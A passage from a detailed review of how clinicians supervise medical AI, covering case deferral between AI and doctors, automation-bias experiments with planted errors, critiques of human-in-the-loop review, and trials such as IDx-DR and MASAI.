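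The tuberculosis results are the most useful for judging when a clinician helps at all. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them, but added nothing to the two strongest, which were much better than the radiologists. The researchers then tuned CoDoC on the test cases themselves, which gives it an unfair advantage, and still found almost nothing to gain. No rule based only on those two systems' confidence could have picked out cases where a radiologist would help much. A hospital with a few thousand past cases could run the same check before it assigns radiologists to supervise.

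Dividing cases between AI and doctors can greatly reduce the doctors' work when the two have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar idea to liver scarring. The AI was better than radiologists at recognising the early stages, but radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis. Dividing the cases accordingly reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

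### Normal chest X-rays

A more cautious design lets the AI decide only when it finds nothing wrong. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) examined a system in live use at two English NHS trusts, where it issued reports on X-rays that it classed as "high confidence normal". Radiologists audited these X-rays, nearly all within 24 hours, so this report classes the arrangement as review of every decision after action. All the researchers worked for Behold.ai, the system's maker, and some also held hospital posts.

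Over six weeks the system processed 4,654 X-rays. The researchers adjusted the thresholds afterwards so that it classed 20% of them, or 930, as normal. The auditors found abnormalities in 36 of those but judged none of them clinically significant. Many were old rib fractures, harmless variations or badly framed images. The paper reports an error rate of 0.77%, which is the 36 errors divided by all 4,654 X-rays. Among the 930 that the system classed as normal, the rate was 3.9%. Although none of the 930 had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be up to 0.3%.

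A much larger study suggests that serious misses do occur. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long silent trial of another company's system at five NHS hospital sites. The system processed new patients' X-rays, but nobody acted on its output. It classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions. That is 0.05% of all the X-rays but 0.25% of those classed as normal, or 1 in 400. A system with that miss rate would have about a 10% chance of making no serious misses in 930 X-rays, so the earlier clean record was weak evidence of safety.

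Whether 1 in 400 is low enough to stop reading these X-rays depends on how much harm a miss does. It is well below the break-even error rate of 1.7% in the first worked example, but far above the break-even rate of 1 in 11,000 for the drug that is occasionally fatal. The harm from a missed lung cancer is probably closer to that in the drug example. Storey and colleagues suggest only that radiologists could read these X-rays after the others, which would save no reading time but would deliver urgent results sooner.

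### Language models

A language model that isn't ready to decide can ask a question before it calls a doctor. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models decide, ask for more information or defer to a doctor on 50 synthetic cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its facts. The models were not told how much was missing. At least two chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the facts revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%. A supplier that replaced one model with another could therefore change which patients see a doctor, even if the instructions stayed the same.

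Letting Qwen choose which fact it received didn't reliably help either. It went on to decide in 68% of cases after getting the fact it had chosen, compared with 57% after a random fact, but that difference could be chance, and it was not reliably right more often. If more information makes a model readier to act without making it more accurate, fewer cases reach a clinician and more errors go uncorrected.

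The best time to hand a case to a clinician may also depend on how much the patient has said. *DoC* (2026) trained a language model to commit to a diagnosis or wait as an emergency conversation unfolded, and compared it with one clinician on 60 dialogues. After 30% of the conversation, the model was right in 70% of cases and the clinician in 62%. By the end, the clinician was right in 90% and the model in 80%. With only one clinician the evidence is limited, but it suggests that outperforming doctors early in a conversation is not a good reason to let a model make the final decision.

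Selection can also apply to single claims within an answer. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method for identifying which critical claims have enough support in the retrieved documents. In development tests with approximate labels, a simple threshold had 99% coverage, and 4.2% of the claims it let through lacked support. The full method lowered that to 1.0%, with 96% coverage. A clinician could then check one doubtful sentence about a dose instead of the whole answer.

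*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system by Strong and colleagues in which a language model passes uncertain cases to a doctor with a written summary of the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. The summary may save the doctor time, but it could also steer her towards the model's error. Leibig and colleagues hid their AI's assessment of referred mammograms to avoid this bias.

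### Delegation criteria and a bowel biopsy

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of York, argue that an AI's confidence shouldn't alone determine who makes a decision. They propose that developers and clinicians use six factors to choose among three routes: AI only, clinician only, or clinician and AI together. Their example is COBIx, an AI that sorts slides of large-bowel biopsies into normal or one of four abnormal categories.

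| Factor | How it applies to COBIx |
|---|---|
| Type of task | Only stained slides of colon or rectal biopsies from adults |
| Clinical context | The patient's history and what the doctor saw during the endoscopy |
| Criticality of the decision | A pathologist sees every abnormal result |
| AI confidence | Only confident normal results can go out automatically |
| Failure modes of the AI | If COBIx proved poor at detecting a certain infection, any suspected case would go to a pathologist |
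| Failure modes of humans | Not used, because pathologists' errors are too varied and poorly defined |

Suppose a man with diarrhoea has a biopsy. If he has had a stem cell transplant, the slide goes straight to a pathologist, because he may have graft-versus-host disease, which the AI system COBIx has not learned to detect. A blurred or folded slide also goes straight to a pathologist. Otherwise, COBIx classifies the slide. If it finds an abnormality with high confidence, a pathologist reviews the slide with the AI's result, sooner if the category is urgent. If its confidence is low, a pathologist reviews the slide and can ask for the AI's prediction.

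If COBIx is confident that the slide is normal and the endoscopy was also normal, the slide can be reported automatically. If the endoscopist saw an inflamed patch, a pathologist has to examine the slide, however confident COBIx is.

Jia and colleagues object that CoDoC relies entirely on the AI whenever the AI is confident enough, even though a wrong decision about cancer does far more harm than one about a trivial finding. A hospital could partly address this by setting stricter thresholds for critical decisions. But proving that an error rate is tiny takes thousands of cases, so sending every critical result to a pathologist is often more practical.

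Their other objection, which is harder to fix with a threshold, is that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that a score computed from a slide can't reflect a transplant mentioned only in the patient's notes. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) tried to predict whether patients had any additional diseases, but so many of the wrong predictions were confident that the team couldn't use uncertainty alone to choose whom to refer.

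The endoscopy check helps because it provides separate evidence about the same bowel. It won't catch every error, since some diseases, such as microscopic colitis, usually look normal during endoscopy. The COBIx workflow is still a proposal, without figures for how many biopsies would take each route or how many errors would get through. Only 30% to 40% of these biopsies are normal, which limits how many could be reported automatically. Two of the paper's authors co-founded Histofy, a company that develops AI for pathology.

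### What old data cannot show

In these simulations, the clinician's decision on a referred case is the one a radiologist made years ago while reading a mix of easy and hard cases. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI assessment. They acknowledge that only a study with new patients can show how radiologists would behave. MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, is one such study.

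Some designs change the mix of cases that clinicians see more than others. In Storey's data, about 47% of all X-rays were abnormal, but the figure would be 57% for radiologists who read only those the AI had not cleared. When the AI also decides confident positive cases, the proportion of abnormal cases may barely change. In the Dutch mammograms, cancer was about as common among the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8). The uncertain examinations were still harder, at least for the AI, whose AUC for detecting cancer was 0.87 on them and 0.96 on the certain ones.

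Clinicians who see only hard cases might miss more, or they might start to see disease where there is none. In the worked example, reviewing only the 200 doubtful cases was cheaper than full review when reviewers caught 60% of errors and changed 0.5% of right answers to wrong ones. Their catch rate on those cases could fall to about 25% before the advantage disappeared. But it would also disappear if they changed 3.5% of the right answers, which seems quite possible for a doctor who knows that the AI was unsure about every case on her list.

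Simulations probably also overstate the time saved because, as Jia and colleagues point out, the AI takes the cases that clinicians finish fastest. If 200 of 1,000 X-rays are plainly normal and take 30 seconds each, while the others take two minutes, removing the 200 saves about 6% of the reading time, not 20%.

Other effects would take years to appear. Junior doctors learn from simple cases first, and Jia and colleagues worry that too few of these would remain. Pathologists who rarely see a normal bowel might also lose their sense of what is normal and how common it is, and so diagnose disease in healthy patients.

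## Experiments on how well clinicians supervise AI

The worked example of 1,000 cases was based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of an AI's errors (*d*) and wrongly change 0.5% of its right answers (*f*). Researchers can measure both rates by giving clinicians AI advice that is deliberately wrong in some cases. Most catch rates they have found are well below 60%.

### When the advice is wrong

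*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known of these experiments, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but really chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

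| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The middle column shows that radiologists also gave a wrong rating in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. The suggestions were right in 70% of the 40 test cases. On these figures, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time overall and the inexperienced ones about 62%, so the inexperienced group would have been right more often if they had copied every suggestion.

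Some of the wrong ratings may have been off by only one step on the scale. The simulated AI was also far less accurate than products in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore takes the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not treat its figures as estimates for routine screening.

Experience made more difference in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each read 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, so the AI may influence very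 experienced readers more than these results suggest.

Wrong advice from a language model can also make doctors' diagnoses less accurate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

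The trial's abstract doesn't report how often physicians caught ChatGPT's errors, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If the group given some flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where the advice was sound, it was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and its errors can't have misled the rest. Physicians who read the flawed advice therefore probably caught closer to half of the errors.

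People may follow bad human advice as readily as bad AI advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more sceptical of the AI. Their odds of reaching a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI read first than when a human did (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

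### When the AI misses something

An AI's omissions can be harder for a reviewer to catch than its wrong suggestions, because an omission leaves nothing to disagree with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's health service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers chose a test set with unusually many AI errors. But the drop suggests that clinicians take the absence of a prompt as reassurance, which would make omissions even harder to catch.

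Clinicians may not notice when AI makes them less thorough. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about a tool that detects bleeding in the skull, only 4 of 65 radiologists said they looked less thoroughly after a negative AI result. According to the paper, respondents may have given the answer that reflects well on them.

Language models are commonly used to draft messages to patients, and the doctor who signs them is the only check. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical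 errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error in it, Medical Economics reports, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits. They missed the error in 65% to 75% of cases, so they must often have edited a draft and left the error in. This is a reason for caution about schemes that promote an AI because reviewers rarely change its output, since an edit doesn't prove that the reviewer found the mistake.

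### Doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone

In 2024 Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. As Sánchez recounts, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Occasional misplaced trust would be tolerable if a doctor and an AI together did better than either alone, but these physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 and scored well below it. The trial did not test why, though Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

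*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the earlier trial's cases with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4. After the clinician and the AI had each analysed a case, the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the system, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%, but the difference between it and the assisted clinicians could be due to chance. The better interface therefore gave clinicians most of the AI's advantage, which doctors in the earlier trial had failed to gain, but they still did no better than the AI alone.

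*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a trial in which a language model improved physicians' management of complex cases, though physicians using the model again did no better than the model alone.

These results support Emanuel's prediction that supervision may eventually make care worse, but only for tidy written cases. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) concedes that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

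### g-AMIE: an AI that needs a doctor's approval

The trials above gave doctors AI advice while they worked on a case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement closer to how a senior doctor supervises a junior one. Google's g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but withholds any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A second program screens each reply and rewrites it if it contains such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads the note and the transcript, makes any edits, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. The doctor doesn't need to be present during the interview, but reviews the case before the patient receives any advice.

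Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Two human comparison groups also worked through each scenario under the same restrictions. One had 20 doctors with a few years' experience, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. The 20 supervising doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had done the interview. Other doctors rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Less experienced doctors |
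|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Supervisor sent the drafted message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after supervision | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

Supervising g-AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study.

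But the supervisors' edits improved diagnostic quality in only 4 of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios and reduced it in 13. Raters approved of the supervisor's final decision in only half of the scenarios, and mostly faulted the editing. Vedadi and colleagues report that the supervisors did consistently correct facts that g-AMIE had made up, so they seem to have been better at checking the note against the transcript than at improving the reasoning.

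The raters may have been too harsh on the edits, because they were judging clinical content and supervisors sometimes rewrote a note to suit billing or to shorten it. Vedadi and colleagues also think the study underestimates clinicians, who had not been trained to interview by text or to hold back advice, which doctors rarely have to do. Google has since tested AMIE with real patients, whose histories are less orderly than an actor's script.

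### What changes the catch rate

**Showing confidence.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the most direct evidence that a confidence signal helps reviewers. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light showing how accurate the advice was likely to be. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

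The ratings were averaged across three language models from different families, so they did not depend on ChatGPT's self-assessment. Such a panel may be better at detecting planted errors than natural ones, because different models often make the same natural mistakes. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

Explanations are a more popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that the studies proposed explainability more often than any other design strategy. But a review of 45 studies, summarised in Vanderbilt (2026), found that explanations can increase trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones. Plain warnings may work better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated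 medical task, though the participants were not clinicians.

**Ease of checking.** People defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can check a box around a polyp by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the work of making one. This may be why AI helps clinicians most reliably with images. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

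**Rarity.** The experiments put errors in 22% to 50% of cases, but a hospital would be unlikely to use an AI that was wrong that often. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), image annotators missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment, annotators missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the images.

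Pooling several annotators' judgements then led to more misses. If each of three reviewers independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. Letting any one reviewer stop the decision would reduce misses to 22% but cause more false alarms. The annotators weren't supervising an AI, but if the effect carries over, experiments overstate how many errors clinicians would catch when an AI is wrong in 2% of cases.

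Reviewers with less time per case presumably catch fewer errors, as in Lijo's model of checking, but experiments have mostly measured workload and catch rates separately. Supervisors in the g-AMIE study found that reviewing and editing took considerable effort, perhaps because g-AMIE's notes were so long. Poor output also creates work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. If a hospital plans its doctors' time around reviewing good drafts, they may have the least time to spare when the drafts are bad.

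In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before making their own judgment scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is probably because the AI was usually right, so being swayed by it helped. But supervision exists for the cases where the AI is wrong, and a trial with planted errors might well find that clinicians do better when they decide first, since the AI's answer can't sway their initial judgment.

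Clinicians who judged first and then consulted the AI improved these decisions in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. The order also affected the AI. When it received the clinician's answers before giving its own, its list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The AI's agreement with a doctor may therefore only repeat her own opinion, unless the software withholds her answer until the AI has finished.

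**Loss of skill.** A supervisor who relies on AI for months may get worse at the task she is supposed to check. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. These doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months after.

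The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. It also does not show that the loss lasts. Patients may still benefit overall when AI is switched on, given the gains in the randomised trial. The danger is that doctors will overlook growths that the AI misses, since finding those depends on their own vigilance.

### The argument against the clinician in the loop

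*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that relying on doctors to review AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't depend on this review as a failsafe. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. It assumes that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably find errors in systems whose workings they can't see.

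In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. Agreeing is easier and safer for her, whatever she believes about the nodule. Huang and colleagues modelled the same conflict between a doctor's interests and the patient's, but in their model the burden on the doctor came from checking the AI's output rather than from disagreeing with it.

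Some failures are invisible to any individual reviewer, however careful. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a later study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not count the sepsis cases the model missed. *Who's really in the loop?*, a 2026 Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, extends this point to harms that fall on particular groups of patients, and calls human review "symbolic reassurance".

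The experiments support the claim that review is no failsafe, but they don't show that it is useless. A doctor who catches a third of 20 errors still spares six or seven patients. The complaint about responsibility would still apply if doctors caught many more errors, because it is about who should be responsible for the errors they miss.

The replies mostly accept the criticism of human oversight and propose ways to improve it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. The endocrinologist in the *BMJ* example arguably lacks at least two of these. The trials of the traffic lights and the side-by-side comparison of diagnoses provide some evidence that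 better interfaces help.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, Abdulnour and colleagues argued for training in supervising AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites work suggesting that AI support helps more when doctors have had such training. But planted errors still misled the 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced the damage, though that trial had no untrained group for comparison.

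A third reply is to ask less of reviewers. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price for hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited roles for now. In the long run, he would evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work where few doctors are available to supervise them. Selective review is one way to limit the clinician's role. A doctor who reviews 200 doubtful cases instead of all 1,000 can spend five times as long on each. Errors are also more common among the doubtful cases (8% instead of 2% in the worked example), which should help her catch more of them, though she may also raise more false alarms.

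### Testing supervision as a component

The table below applies the cost rule to the measured catch rates, using the earlier figures of 1,000 for an error, 5 for a review and 0.5% of right answers changed to wrong ones.

| Reviewers and task | Errors caught | AI error rate above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists rating mammograms | 20% | 4.9% |
| Very experienced radiologists rating mammograms | 46% | 2.2% |
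| Screening readers finding cancers that the AI missed | 39% | 2.5% |
| Primary care doctors checking draft messages | 25–35% | 2.8–3.9% |
| AI-trained physicians diagnosing written cases | about 62% (estimated) | 1.6% |

If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewing every case would be worthwhile only in the last row of the table. Reviewing only the 200 doubtful cases, where the error rate is 8%, would be worthwhile in every row. For a drug that is occasionally fatal, even the weakest reviewers in the table would be worthwhile, but they would miss four out of five errors. A hospital with only such reviewers for such a drug needs a better check or a narrower task for the AI.

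These figures range from 20% to 62% across tasks and levels of experience, so a hospital can't assume that any of them applies to its own reviewers. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) found comparatively few studies that tested people and algorithms together in real clinical settings. A hospital that writes "a doctor reviews every output" into its safety case is relying on a review process that it has probably never tested, although it would demand an error rate for the AI.

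An organization that uses clinical AI could measure how often its doctors catch the AI's errors by planting errors in their review queue. For example, it could insert lisinopril renewals for invented patients with no recent potassium result, and have the software block any that a doctor approves. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, the test requires 5,000 cases, which a group of doctors could share. The planted errors should include both omissions and wrong recommendations, in roughly the proportions in which the AI makes them.

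The hospital also has to count how often reviewers overrule correct answers, or it will reward doctors who reject everything doubtful. If reviewers overrule 5 of 1,000 correct answers, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%, a range wide enough to change whether review is worthwhile. Planting errors will change the rates of both missed errors and false alarms, since people who see errors more often tend to miss fewer and raise more false alarms. Sánchez suggests also auditing how well clinicians perform without AI, which would reveal a loss of skill before a patient depends on their judgement alone to catch an AI mistake.

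## Trials of clinical AI with reduced supervision

Only trials with real patients can show whether reducing supervision harms patients. Tests with planted errors or old scans can show how many mistakes a supervisor would catch. Trials of reduced supervision with real patients are rare. Basu (2026), commenting on one of them, notes that most evaluations of language models in medicine use simulated settings, where the output doesn't affect patients. The best evidence comes from narrow systems that read images, and most of it comes from a single trial of mammograms.

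### IDx-DR: an eye test without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best early. IDx-DR looks for this damage in photographs and is designed to report a result without a specialist looking at them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff with four hours' training took four photographs of each patient's retinas. The system then reported that the patient had more than mild disease, that they did not, or that the image quality was insufficient. To check its answers, an expert reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes.

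Of the 819 patients with both results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR detected it in 173. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, partly on this evidence, as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

The system gave 581 patients an all-clear, but 25 of them had disease it had missed, so about 4% of the all-clears were wrong. The researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients, so the figure would be nearer 3% in an ordinary clinic. An eye specialist examines every patient with a positive result, but nobody reviews an all-clear. Most of the missed cases were not urgent, since the system detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

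The "insufficient quality" result is an early form of abstention. It is useful because staff learn within seconds that a photograph is too poor to grade, and they can retake it or use drops to widen the pupil. Only 65% of patients had adequate photographs at the first attempt, but 96% eventually got a result.

The other 33 patients never got a result, and 10 of them had the disease. If a clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, it refers 183 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 88%. If it treats a missing result as negative, it refers only 173, or 83%, which is below the trial's target for sensitivity.

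But this check assesses the photograph, not the diagnosis. The system accepted the photographs of all 25 patients whose disease it missed, so the check could not have protected any of them.

IDx-DR is also designed to detect only one disease. It did not flag 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. A patient who hears that the test found nothing may skip the eye examination that would have found these signs.

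The trial compared diagnoses but did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them lost their sight. Whether the test prevents sight loss depends partly on how many people take it, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a later randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. A test that misses one case in eight is a clear improvement for a patient who would otherwise not be examined.

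Manufacturers have continued to run prospective studies of newer products. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of another autonomous system in more than 1,200 patients. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the maker of IDx-DR ran a new study at eight clinics in 2023 for a version that takes one photograph per eye with a handheld camera. Running a new study for a changed product is a good precedent for language models, whose suppliers change them far more often.

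### MASAI: one radiologist or two

Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI's risk score could decide which mammograms need both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the software, Transpara, set the amount of human reading:

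| Transpara's risk score | Share of mammograms | Radiologists | What they saw from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | about 70% | One | The score |
| 8–9 | about 20% | One | The score, then marks on suspicious spots |
| 10 | about 10% | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious spots |
| None (software failure) | 342 mammograms | Two | Nothing |

Radiologists first read each mammogram without the marks and then turned them on. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone. When the software failed, the mammogram got the usual two readers, so a technical fault led to more supervision.

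*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
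|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers than without it. A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues suggests that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI had contributed nothing, dropping most of the second readings should have led radiologists to find up to 23 fewer cancers.

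The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more of them because AI would save time. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial only narrowly met this standard. Even an 18% increase would mean only about one extra interval cancer per 3,200 women, which is reassuring for a change that nearly halves the reading.

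Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Chance could explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until the next screening, and finding them early may still help. Others might never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group, though about half of the increase was high-grade. Two years of follow-up can't separate these explanations or show whether fewer women die.

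### What MASAI leaves open

MASAI tested the combined effect of an AI that set the number of readers, displayed its score, marked suspicious spots and prompted recalls. Better detection among high-risk women could have hidden worse detection among the low-risk women who had only one reader. The researchers can't check this by comparing low-risk women in the two groups, because they didn't run the software on the control group's mammograms.

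The low scores are some cause for concern. In earlier retrospective studies of the same software version, only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. Under MASAI's rules, a single reader would have examined the mammograms of the other 55%, knowing beforehand that the AI had given them low scores. The eye-tracking study of English screening readers suggests that the absence of a warning can make people overlook cancers.

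The safeguard during the trial was also weak. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked that AI-supported screening was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. But a rate of 3.1 would also have passed, even with about 40% fewer cancers found than with standard reading. A hospital that copies the design should set its minimum relative to its own usual detection rate.

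Radiologists at a single unit, most with over five years' experience, read all the mammograms, which came from one make of machine. When the trial's final results appeared in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

### Mammograms with no human reader

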